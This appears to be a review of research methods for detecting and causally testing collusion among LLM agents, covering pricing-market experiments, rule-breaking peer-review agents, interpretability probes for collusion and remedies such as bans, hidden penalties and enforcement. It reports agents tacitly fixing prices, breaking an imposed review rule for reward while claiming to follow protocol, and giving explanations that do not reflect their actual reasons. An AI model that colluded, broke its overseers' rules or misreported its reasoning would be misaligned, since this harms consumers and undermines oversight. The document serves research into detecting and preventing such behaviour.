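Mutual information, which Berg and colleagues used to draw graphs of agents' internal states, can be high both for agents that imitate each other and for agents that merely share a model. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, recommend a finer measure. It splits the information that two agents' actions carry about an outcome into four parts:

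information from both = redundancy + unique to A + unique to B + synergy

Redundancy is information that either action provides by itself. Synergy is information that only the two actions together provide.

The standard example of synergy is the exclusive-or. Two people each toss a fair coin, and the outcome is 1 if the coins differ and 0 if they match. Knowing one coin leaves the outcome at fifty-fifty, but knowing both is enough to work it out, so the whole bit of information is synergy. If two agents always make the same choice and the outcome is that choice, knowing either agent's action is enough, so the whole bit is redundancy.

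Most cases are less clear. A tester can measure the information from A, from B and from both, but three measurements can't determine four unknowns without a further assumption. A common assumption is that redundancy equals the smaller of the two agents' individual amounts. Suppose the outcome is 1 only if both coins show heads. Each coin then carries 0.31 bits and the two together carry 0.81, so this assumption gives a redundancy of 0.31 and a synergy of 0.50. Another method that Riedl and Rosas describe gives a synergy of 0.31 for the same coins.

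Agents that always act alike can produce only redundancy, since synergy requires the parts to differ. But neither synergy nor redundancy proves or rules out influence. The coins in the exclusive-or never affect each other, and their synergy comes from the rule that turns them into an outcome. Likewise, two agents that pick words at random in a two-word naming game have a full bit of synergy about whether they match. An agent that copies its partner is influenced by it but produces redundancy. A tester therefore has to compare the measured values with those from agents that do not interact.

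### A guessing game that requires different roles

*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) makes such comparisons in a game where identical behaviour usually fails. Ten agents each guess a whole number from 0 to 50, and the guesses must add up to a hidden number. After each round, an agent is shown only its own guesses and whether the total was too high or too low, and it isn't told how many others are playing.

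Suppose the hidden number is 137. If all ten agents guess 13, the total is 130, and if they all guess 14, it is 140. Agents that always act alike will keep alternating between these totals. The group can reach 137 if seven agents guess 14 and three guess 13, but nobody assigns those roles.

Riedl ran 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents with each of three prompts:

- The plain prompt explained the game and recommended guessing the midpoint of the remaining range.
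- The persona prompt also gave each agent an invented identity, such as a quantum computing engineer who likes classical music.
- The perspective prompt added an instruction to think about what others might guess and to complement them.

Riedl then measured whether two agents' current guesses together carried information about their next guesses that neither carried alone. Another measure was how well the guesses of three agents predicted the group's next error. The analysis compared the results with two kinds of shuffled record:

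- Dealing each round's guesses out again at random among the agents keeps the total but breaks up stable roles, because an agent that always guessed low no longer does.
- Cutting the record into blocks of two rounds and reordering the blocks, with all agents' guesses moved together, keeps the roles but disrupts how behaviour develops over time.

Ten agents that respond to the same feedback can also produce patterns over time without responding to each other, and reordering the blocks disrupts those patterns too. Riedl therefore added a baseline of simulated agents that each search for the midpoint independently.

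Overall, pairs of agents showed more synergy than the shuffled records. Stable differences between agents were more common with personas, and even more common with the perspective prompt. Three agents' guesses predicted the group's next error better than the shuffled records did only when the agents had the perspective prompt. Adding the third agent to the most informative pair improved the prediction by almost nothing, so most of this predictability came from overlapping information.

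Groups with more of both redundancy and synergy did better, but neither alone predicted which groups would succeed. Riedl interprets this to mean that performance requires both shared aims and distinct roles. In the example, a shared aim keeps everyone near 13 or 14, and distinct roles split the group between the two numbers.

This interpretation is plausible, but the evidence for it is limited. The statistical link is a correlation (p = 0.014), and success rates did not differ significantly between the three prompts. When Riedl repeated the experiment with four other models, three did worse with the perspective prompt than with personas alone. Qwen3's success rate, for example, was 58 per cent of groups with the perspective prompt and 71 per cent with personas alone. Its agents often reasoned in circles when 8 had been too low and 9 too high, because they could not reconcile that feedback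 with a search for a single number. The perspective prompt also included an instruction to consider other agents' roles, so any roles that appeared were partly a response to that instruction.

Success in this game isn't proof of coordination either. In preliminary tests, the odds of success were about 50 per cent higher at a sampling temperature of 1 than at 0. One likely reason is that random differences between agents can break the deadlock.

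### Estimates from short records

Short records inflate estimates of information. Riedl's main analysis classifies each guess as high or low, so a pair of agents has four possible current states and four possible next states, or 16 combinations. Ten rounds provide only nine transitions. If every guess were an independent coin toss, the true information would be zero, but a simple estimate would average about 0.13 bits after 50 transitions and about 0.3 bits after 20. Using three categories instead of two raises the number of combinations to 81.

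Riedl corrected for this bias in several ways, and the conclusions depend on the correction. With three categories and a correction for steady trends, pair synergy was significant for the plain and persona prompts but not for the perspective prompt. When Riedl used the independent searchers as the baseline instead, it was significant only for the perspective prompt (p = 0.025). Riedl considers this the stricter test, which is reasonable because it accounts for agents that simply follow the feedback. But because the result reverses with the correction, it needs to be repeated on longer records.

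The tests are also too weak to classify a single group. One test checks whether the group's total error predicts its own future better than the agents' separate guesses do. Only about 3.5 per cent of groups passed it at the 5 per cent level, no more than expected by chance. The evidence for synergy on this test comes from pooling 600 groups.

A group stops playing when it succeeds, so unsuccessful groups leave longer records and have more time to develop complex patterns. To compare performance fairly, Riedl used only the first ten rounds. The fastest groups, about 23 per cent of the total, had already finished by then. To compensate for their absence, Riedl gave extra weight to similar groups that were still playing.

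Tests on pairs can also miss synergy completely. If three people each toss a coin and the outcome is whether the number of heads is odd, knowing how any two coins landed doesn't help predict the outcome.

### Should synergy define emergence?

In their October 2026 paper, Riedl and Rosas argue that researchers use "emergence" too loosely for anyone to compare or refute their claims. They propose calling a system's behaviour emergent only if the system carries synergistic information about an outcome that matters for the task, so that a claim of emergence can be clearly refuted.

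The main technical objection is that researchers have no agreed way to measure synergy. Different methods can give different values for the same system, such as 0.50 and 0.31 for the pair of coins, and no measure can have all the properties researchers want. A full decomposition is also unmanageable with six or more agents, so studies of larger groups use pairs, triplets or summary figures instead. Researchers must also decide what counts as a part, which outcome to use and how far ahead to look, because these choices don't follow from the theory. Riedl and Rosas acknowledge these limits and recommend reporting the choices, trying at least one alternative, and first running the calculation on cases with known answers, such as the exclusive-or.

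Others may object that simpler measures are enough. Riedl and Rosas agree that these are useful and see the decomposition mainly as a guide to what each one measures, which is a more modest position than the paper's title suggests.

Dangerous group behaviour can also be almost entirely redundant, which is a more serious problem for someone testing a system for harm. Thirty copies that make the same bad bet have no synergy, and neither do sellers that always charge the same high price, so low synergy is not a sign of safety. Riedl and Rosas point out that high synergy doesn't show what caused a pattern. To find the cause, they recommend randomly varying something, such as the prompt.

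### Controls for influence

A more direct way to test for influence is to change what an agent can respond to. In the simplest control, each agent gets the same prompt and the same outside events but no information about the others. Any agreement that remains comes from similarity or shared events. But removing information can change the task. A seller that can't see its rivals' prices faces a different problem from one that can, and may behave differently for that reason alone.

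Replacing the partner with a recording avoids this, because the prompt looks the same as in a live game. The tester records the partner's moves in several earlier runs and plays each recording to a new copy of the agent. If the agent behaves the same way whatever the recording contains, it isn't responding to its partner. If its behaviour changes with the recording, it is responding, and comparing these runs with live games shows whether it matters that the partner responds in turn. Recordings become less realistic as the new game departs from the old one. A recorded seller may appear to punish a price cut that never happened, so early rounds are the most reliable.

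The invented records that Chen used to study favouritism are a version of this control. Barrie and Törnberg, whom Chen cites, object that emergent behaviour in language models can't be distinguished from recall of training text. The invented records help answer this objection, because Chen's agents copied even a record in which their own group favoured the other group. An agent repeating the textbook result on group bias would have favoured its own group. A recording is therefore more useful when influence and recall would lead to different choices.

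Pairing different models tests whether agreement depends on the agents sharing a model. If two copies of one model match but models from different providers don't, shared tendencies are a likely explanation, although the substituted model may also be worse at coordinating. If different models still match, the agents may be influencing each other, or both models may have learned the same convention from similar training text. Running each model with no information passing between the agents helps separate these explanations.

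A tester can check for coordination without new runs by keeping one agent's record in order and shuffling the rounds in the other's. Two sellers that both charge 1.80 in every round agree just as much after shuffling, so their agreement is no evidence that either responds to the other. If one seller regularly cuts its price a round after the other does, shuffling removes the pattern. However, it also removes shared trends, so two sellers that start high and independently lower their prices over 30 rounds will look coordinated when compared with shuffled records. Pairing each seller, round by round, with one from a different run preserves the trend while ensuring that the two never interacted.

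Detectors that read agents' internal states need controls too. Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, found that activation probes could flag colluding groups in a card game with scores of 0.99 to 1.00, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The probes carried over only partly to collusion that nobody had instructed. In November 2026, *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* added agents that were instructed to collude and refused. A probe trained by the published method did not distinguish them from colluders (0.46). A probe trained with refusers as examples scored 1.00, but only 0.61 when the instruction was removed from the model's input, so it had mostly detected the instruction rather than the decision. A probe trained on agents that had freely chosen whether to collude scored higher than this, at 0.73, with the instruction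 removed.

### The validity critique

Chen also cites a finding that about 90 per cent of studies of simulated societies break at least one principle of valid design. The source is *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025), whose pilot review found a violation in 35 of 39 papers. The September 2026 version covers 576 studies from 350 papers. It found that 91.1 per cent broke at least one of six principles and only 14 studies met them all. The table gives the share of studies that met each principle, leaving out those with too little information to judge:

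| Principle | What it requires | All studies | Strategic games and social dilemmas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profile | agents have different backgrounds, traits or roles | 85.4% | 80.2% |
| Interaction | agents respond to each other, not to figures the researcher supplies | 92.6% | 92.3% |
| Memory | agents keep information from earlier rounds | 83.5% | 86.8% |
| Minimal control | the prompt doesn't steer agents towards the result | 46.7% | 45.7% |
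| Unawareness | models can't work out what the experiment is testing | 37.7% | 17.3% |
| Realism | the study compares its results with data on people | 36.1% | 32.3% |

A headline figure near 90 per cent is unsurprising, because most studies fail each of the last three principles. At these rates, only about 4 per cent of studies would meet all six principles if the principles were independent. The individual rates are more informative, but the rate for minimal control depends heavily on which judge assesses the prompts. Of the six language models the audit used as judges, GPT-5.6 Terra accepted 28 per cent of the studies and Gemini 3.7 Flash accepted 73 per cent. On average, the judges agreed only moderately with human reviewers.

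Rerunning five published experiments gave more direct evidence. In one about fake news, the prompt had told agents to show confirmation bias, the tendency to believe what fits one's existing views. Deleting that instruction reduced the share of agents that believed the news from 56 to 33 per cent. In another, agents given a list of who was friends with whom tended to form the stable patterns that a well-known theory of friendship predicts. The share of such patterns fell from 61 to 34 per cent when agents had to infer the relationships from conversation. Agents also followed a majority less often when they met it in a discussion than when they read a vote count, so tests that list everyone's choices may overstate conformity in conversation. The fifth experiment, on how friendship networks grow, gave similar results after the redesign.

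The critique applies to studies that draw conclusions about human society or human-like behaviour. It explicitly excludes studies concerned only with how a particular group of machines behaves, which include most tests of trading or bidding agents. These tests don't need human data, and identical agents are the right choice if competing firms will deploy the same product. Steering is still a concern in them, as with the prompt in which Yao and colleagues recommended low bids. *The PIMMUR Principles* suggests checking whether the simulation could still run if a sentence were deleted. If it could, but the reported effect would probably disappear, the sentence is steering the result.

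## Finding the cause by changing one thing and running again

Recordings and shuffled records can show that agents respond to each other, but they don't explain why the agents keep prices high or go on breaking a rule. To look for the cause, a tester can save a run at a chosen moment, change one thing and let the run continue.

Researchers can change a software agent's belief by editing its notes and leave everything else as it was, but they can't do this with people. Fish and colleagues draw the comparison with a 2024 study of managers by Han, Huffman and Liu. Managers with weaker cognitive skills favoured undercutting competitors, overestimated how much it would earn, and charged lower prices in practice. Their belief in undercutting may have lowered their prices, or their weaker skills may have done so in some other way. Nobody could test this by changing only the managers' beliefs.

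The tester also needs to continue some runs without changing anything, because a model that picks its words partly at random won't repeat itself exactly. In one experiment described below, pairs of agents that had been breaking a rule together kept breaking it in 83 per cent of episodes when nothing changed. Without that figure, a rate of 78 per cent after a change might look like an effect of the change.

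Starting from the same saved history also requires fewer runs. Comparing separate runs of two markets like Lee's takes about 40 runs of each to detect a difference of 0.25 in the collusion index. If the tester instead continues each saved history with and without a change, and the difference between the two continuations has a standard deviation of 0.2, about seven histories would be enough. Seven may not represent the full range of markets, though.

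### Why the agents' explanations are not enough

The reasons agents give for their actions can be wrong or incomplete, though reading them would be easier than running the experiment again. Lee treats agents' written plans only as description, citing a 2023 study by Turpin and colleagues that showed a model's stated reasoning need not reflect the computation behind its action. Models are also unreliable at predicting how they would act in other circumstances, according to a 2024 study by Manning, Zhu and Horton that Fish and colleagues cite.

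*Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, autumn 2026) studied agents that checked each other's work under a rule that required them to reject it. One DeepSeek agent wrote that it should "still follow protocol" and then broke the rule by accepting the work.

In *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, Garra (2026) secretly deducted a penalty from the profits of agents that charged high prices. Prices were lower than without the penalty, but a search of the agents' plans for words such as "penalty" and "fine" found no clear sign that they had recognised it. The agents saw only their reduced profits, so their explanations weren't necessarily false, but someone who relied on them would have missed why prices were lower.

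Stated reasons are still useful for suggesting causes to test.

### Implanting a plan

Fish and colleagues tested whether expressing a fear of price wars in their written plans makes agents set higher prices. They used their GPT-4 runs with two prompts, one emphasising profit and the other undercutting. About 60 per cent of the 239 plan sentences that mentioned price wars came from agents with the profit prompt, which had led to higher prices.

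An agent that mentions a price war might be trying to start one, so the researchers compared each of the 239 sentences with reference sentences about avoiding a price war and about starting one. They used a program that turns each sentence into a list of 3,072 numbers, with similar lists for sentences with similar meanings. Of the 239 sentences, 221 were closer to the reference sentences about avoiding a price war.

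They then chose three of these sentences, all advising against sharp price cuts or constant undercutting. For each of the 42 sessions, each of the two agents and each period from 2 to 13, they reset the run to just before that period. They replaced the agent's plans with one of the sentences and erased its separate file of insights, which might have contradicted the new plan. They then compared the price the agent set with its price in the original run. This gave 42 × 2 × 12 × 3 = 3,024 comparisons.

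In a second test, they implanted four sentences in favour of undercutting, for 4,032 comparisons. The average price changes, in the market where the competitive price is 1.47 and the monopoly price 1.92, were:

| Implanted plan | All sessions | Profit prompt | Undercutting prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid a price war | +0.039 | +0.020 | +0.058 |
| Undercut the rival | −0.038 | −0.050 | −0.025 |

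The second test strengthens the first considerably. Erasing the insights could have changed prices by itself, as could any change in the model during the months between the original runs and the implants. But these would have affected both tests in much the same way, so they can't explain why prices rose in one and fell in the other. The difference of 0.077 between the two implants comes from what the sentences said. A tester could measure each implant's effect separately by adding a third implant unrelated to price strategy.

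The statistical significance is less certain than the published p-value (below 0.0001) suggests, because the 3,024 comparisons come from only 42 sessions and each original price serves as the baseline for three implants.

Fish and colleagues infer from the differences between prompts that agents with the profit prompt were already inclined to avoid price wars, even when their plans didn't mention price wars. The differences might also arise because these agents were already charging more, which left them less room to raise prices and more room to cut them.

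The rise of 0.039 is also small, about 4 per cent of the gap between cost and the monopoly price, and the test covers a single price early in a run of 300 periods. So the experiment shows that a written warning about price wars can raise a price, but not how much such warnings contribute to the final price level. Deleting every warning as it appears and letting the run continue to the end would test that better.

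### Rewards and punishments in the price record

Fish and colleagues also looked for rewards and punishments in the prices themselves. They fitted this equation to periods 101 to 300 of the original runs:

price now = c + a × own last price + b × rival's last price

The constant c differs for each seller in each run, so b measures responses within a run rather than differences between high-price and low-price runs. If b is positive, a seller tends to lower its price after its rival does (a punishment) and raise it after its rival does (a reward). If a is positive, the response fades over several periods instead of ending at once.

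Garra repeated the analysis with DeepSeek-V3.1:

| Study and prompt | a: own last price | b: rival's last price |
|---|---|---|
| Fish and colleagues, profit prompt | 0.484 | 0.103 |
| Fish and colleagues, undercutting prompt | 0.280 | 0.022 |
| Garra, profit prompt | 0.919 | 0.077 |
| Garra, undercutting prompt | 0.829 | 0.165 |

Suppose a rival cuts its price by 0.10 for one period and then restores it. According to the first row of the table, a seller responds by charging 0.010 less in the next period, then 0.005 less, then 0.002 less.

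Fish and colleagues describe this pattern as consistent with rewards and punishments, but it's also consistent with ordinary competition. A seller that cares only about the current round should charge 1.66 if it expects its rival to charge 1.92, and 1.47 if it expects 1.47, so its price moves by about 0.42 for every 1.00 change in the price it expects from its rival. If it expects its rival to repeat its last price, b would be about 0.42 without any punishment. A real punishment should take the price below what such a seller would charge.

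The measured responses also seem too weak to deter price cuts. If both sellers charged the monopoly price and one permanently cut its price to 1.66, the coefficients in the first row imply that the other would eventually lower its price by only about 0.05. The seller that made the cut would then earn about 39 per period, up from 33.7. Either something other than the measured response keeps prices up, or agents respond to large cuts much more strongly than to the small changes that make up most of the record.

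The two studies differ on which prompt produces the stronger response. Fish and colleagues found a larger b with the profit prompt, while Garra found a larger b with the undercutting prompt. Neither difference is significant at the 5 per cent level when calculated from the published standard errors, so the discrepancy may be due to chance. In both studies, however, the profit prompt led to higher prices, so a larger b is not a reliable sign of more collusion.

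The regression has other limits. A shared trend can look like a response, as it can with shuffled records. The equation also assumes that agents respond as strongly to price rises as to cuts, whereas punishment is a response to cuts. And the regression can't detect a threat that works perfectly, because nobody cuts a price and so nobody retaliates; only a forced price cut can then reveal the threat.

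### What keeps an established pattern going

Cahyono's October 2026 experiment applied the reset method to pairs of agents that had already learned to break a rule together. Each agent checked a short computer program for faults. The two then exchanged messages of up to 200 characters and decided whether to accept each other's work. The rule allowed an agent to accept only after receiving the complete log of its partner's work. The logs were at least 2,000 characters long and never fitted, so an agent that followed the rule had to reject everything. But agents earned 10 points for each verdict that matched the real quality of the work, so accepting usually raised their score.

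Cahyono calls an episode collusive if both agents accept. Once a pair had done this twice, Cahyono saved its history and continued it under different conditions, using 15 histories for each of three models. Most continuations lasted five episodes. This table gives the percentage of episodes in which both agents accepted:

| Change after the pattern formed | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
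|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83 | 100 | 100 |
| Reward stops without notice | 78 | 100 | 100 |
| Reward stops and agents are told | 56 | 100 | 97 |
| Unexplained penalty for accepting | 66 | 100 | 98 |
| Penalty with an audit message | 19 | 82 | 86 |
| One agent replaced, reward stops | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One agent replaced, reward continues | 33 | 79 | 49 |
| Both memories erased, reward stops | 0 | 0 | 0 |
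| Past messages erased, reward stops | 0 | 100 | 45 |
| Private reflections erased, reward stops | 66 | 100 | 90 |
| Reasons for verdicts erased, reward stops | 26 | 99 | 100 |

In 150 episodes per model, the agents in a pair never both accepted if the pair had never received a reward. The reward was therefore necessary to start joint acceptance, but most pairs continued without it. Past rewards may still have influenced them, though. In a small follow-up with five GPT-6-Luna histories, Cahyono let agents remember only their last five episodes. Joint acceptance fell as the rewarded episodes dropped out of memory and was zero from the fourth episode on. With full memory, it stayed at 72 per cent for ten episodes.

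The penalty is a weaker test than it seems, because it only made accepting correct work score the same as rejecting it. Accepting earned 10 points for a correct verdict and lost 10 for breaking the rule, while rejecting earned zero. A larger penalty might have worked. The audit message had a strong effect only on GPT-6-Luna, which suggests that this model responded more to an explanation than to a lower score.

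After a new agent replaced one of the pair and the reward stopped, the remaining agent still accepted in 73, 99 and 56 per cent of its verdicts for the three models, while the newcomer never accepted. The remaining agent therefore didn't need its old partner to keep accepting, and its example alone didn't persuade the newcomer.

When the reward continued, the pair often returned to joint acceptance. With GPT-6-Luna, this happened within five episodes in 15 of 30 runs, compared with 2 of 15 when both agents were new. With Gemini, it happened in 13 of 15 runs, compared with 4 of 15. The rates were higher than for new pairs partly because only one agent had to learn to accept. Gemini was the only model with which the newcomer accepted clearly more often beside an experienced partner than beside another new agent.

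**Memory.** Erasing the agents' entire memory ended the pattern in every history, so the pattern depended on that memory. When Cahyono erased only part of it, GPT-6-Luna continued the pattern only if it kept the past messages, while DeepSeek continued whichever part was removed. DeepSeek may still have used each part, because the remaining parts may have held the same information. A tester could check this by starting with an empty memory and restoring one part at a time.

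**The impossible rule.** Cahyono also told agents that they could now send complete logs, and planted faults in one agent's work. The other agent accepted the faulty work in none of 45 cases with GPT-6-Luna and DeepSeek and in 2 of 45 with Gemini. Agents with empty memories never accepted it. Cahyono concludes that removing the cause ended the collusion, but the experiment introduced the repair and the planted faults at the same time. It had no condition with faulty work and the old message limit, so the agents might have rejected some of this work even without the repair.

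In a further test, an auditor asked GPT-6-Luna agents whether their partner had sent the complete log. The partner lost 10 points if the agent honestly answered "no". None of the 60 answers from colluding agents was a lie. This suggests that the agents had more likely learned to see a summary as good enough than to be loyal to a partner.

That belief is also why the results may not apply to price-fixing. An agent gains by accepting correct work whatever its partner does, but a seller that keeps its price high loses customers if its rival undercuts it. Each agent in this experiment had learned a profitable way to break a rule and didn't have to trust the other.

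Cahyono tried the method in a pricing market with five pairs of GPT-6-Luna agents. Three pairs settled on collusive prices. When Cahyono replaced one seller, the new seller's first price was near the highest price mentioned in its prompt, well above the monopoly price. The replacement disrupted the old prices but didn't restore competition. A replacement test works only if new agents behave properly by default, so a tester should run new agents together before using them as replacements.

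The persistence also varied with the task. One pilot used five GPT-6-Luna histories in which the agents searched databases. Telling these agents that the reward had stopped reduced joint acceptance to 1 of 25 episodes.

### Prohibitions and enforcement

Trying a remedy can also test what caused a problem, but a remedy may work without removing the original cause. For example, aspirin can cure a headache that wasn't caused by a lack of aspirin.

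The experiments in *Institutional AI* compared a prohibition with enforcement in the two-product quantity game that Lin and colleagues had used to study market division. Pairs of agents played without any rule, with a written ban on collusion and market division in the prompt, or under a program that watched the market and imposed penalties. There were 90 runs per condition. A score of 4 means severe market division:

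| | No rule | Ban in the prompt | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score, all pairs | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with severe division | 50% | 44% | 6% |
| GPT-5-mini pairs | 2.93 | 3.60 | 2.07 |
| Grok 4 Fast pairs | 3.20 | 2.40 | 1.53 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash pairs | 2.80 | 2.73 | 1.93 |

The ban made little difference overall. GPT-5-mini pairs divided the market more with the ban than without it, but each figure for a single model comes from only 15 runs. If those runs varied as much as the full set, chance would produce a gap this large about one time in eleven.

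The enforcement program issued warnings, then fines of 35, 75 or 100 per cent of a round's profit, and finally suspensions. In the version of the game described earlier, complete division raises a firm's profit by 356 per round, to 1,800. The lowest fine would take 630 of that, so division stops being profitable if the firm expects a fine in more than about 57 per cent of rounds.

This supports the view that the agents divided the market because it was profitable. However, enforcement changed the prompt as well as the payoffs, since agents received a notice every round about their status, possible penalties and how to recover. Running the notices without fines, and the fines without notices, would separate their effects. The program also checked for the same concentration and specialisation that determined the scores, so agents could have improved their scores without competing harder on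 output. The reported fall in profits doesn't show whether they competed harder, because the fines contributed to it.

Keppo and colleagues told agents in their two-seller pricing market to avoid collusion, but didn't explain how. This instruction lowered the average price of patient GPT-5-mini pairs from 2.31 to 1.04, which is 29 per cent below the competitive price. Chance is not a plausible explanation for such a large difference, even with five runs per condition.

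The instruction did not restore normal competition. If both sellers charge 1.04, each earns about 2 per period, roughly a tenth of its competitive profit, so a firm would have little reason to keep such an instruction in its agent's prompt. The agents may have taken "avoid collusion" to mean "charge little more than cost".

Both studies used GPT-5-mini, so the choice of model can't explain why the effect appeared in only one. The difference between the games is a more likely reason. In the pricing market, an agent can obey the ban by charging less. In the quantity game, firms also have an innocent reason to specialise, so an agent might obey the ban as it understands it and still leave one product to its rival. The scores also measure how the firms divide the market, not how much they charge. Average total profit fell by about 4 per cent with the ban, so the agents may have competed slightly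 more in ways that the scores didn't capture.

The wording of the instructions differed too. Testing both wordings in both games would show whether the wording or the game matters more.

### A warning, a hidden penalty and a new seller

Garra's September 2026 experiment compared three remedies in one pricing market, using DeepSeek-V3.1 and the two prompts from Fish and colleagues. The first added a sentence to the prompt saying that a regulator monitored the market and that sustained high prices might lead to penalties. The second was the hidden penalty, which grew with the size and duration of the overcharge. The third added a seller that picked a random price between 1.43 and 1.52 each period.

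Each price and price index in this table is an average over seven runs:

| Change | Price, profit prompt | Price, undercutting prompt | Index, profit prompt | Index, undercutting prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.73 | 1.40 | 0.57 | −0.17 |
| Warning | 1.58 | 1.45 | 0.24 | −0.04 |
| Hidden penalty | 1.51 | 1.43 | 0.08 | −0.09 |
| Random third seller | 1.33 | 1.29 | −0.37 | −0.57 |

With the profit prompt, the warning removed more than half of the excess and the hidden penalty removed most of it. With only seven runs per cell, it is uncertain which remedy works better. Garra also reports that with either remedy, the difference between the prompts was no longer statistically significant. This is weaker evidence that the remedies work than a direct comparison with the untreated runs, especially since the gap narrowed partly because prices rose with the undercutting prompt.

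The hidden penalty is the more informative test of cause, because it changed what the agents earned without changing their instructions. It was also large enough to make charging the monopoly price less profitable than competing. If both sellers had kept charging that price, the penalty would eventually have taken about 16 of each seller's 33.7 in profit, leaving about 17, compared with the 22.3 they could earn by competing. Cahyono's penalty only cancelled the gain from breaking the rule, which may be one reason it worked less well. Another is that it began after the pattern had formed, whereas Garra's applied while agents were still learning. Preventing a pattern is a different test from ending one, so a penalty that does one may not do the other.

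Adding a third seller lowered prices the most, but this remedy is the hardest to interpret because a new seller lowers the competitive price, here from 1.47 to about 1.39, even if nobody was colluding. Garra correctly uses the lower benchmark, but the monopoly price also falls, to 1.56. The gap between the two benchmarks is therefore narrower, and the same price difference changes the index more. The −0.37 in the table corresponds to a price only 0.06 below the competitive level. Keeping two sellers and replacing one with the random program would better test whether high prices depend on an understanding between two agents.

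### Matching the test to the suspected cause

| Suspected cause | What to change | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| A written plan | Implant the plan, its opposite and an unrelated sentence | Behaviour follows the content of the implant |
| Fear of retaliation | Replace the rival with a program that never retaliates | The agent learns to undercut it |
| Actual retaliation | Force one seller to cut its price | The other goes below its selfish best reply, then returns |
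| The current payoff | Add a large hidden penalty | Behaviour changes although the prompt stays the same |
| A particular partner | Replace one agent and keep the other's memory | The remaining agent also changes |
| Memory of earlier rounds | Erase all of it, then restore one part at a time | The pattern stops, then returns with a certain part |
| A rule that agents can't follow | Repair the rule and leave the tasks unchanged | Violations stop only after the repair |
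| The wording of an instruction | Use the same two wordings in two different games | The same wording has the same effect in both |
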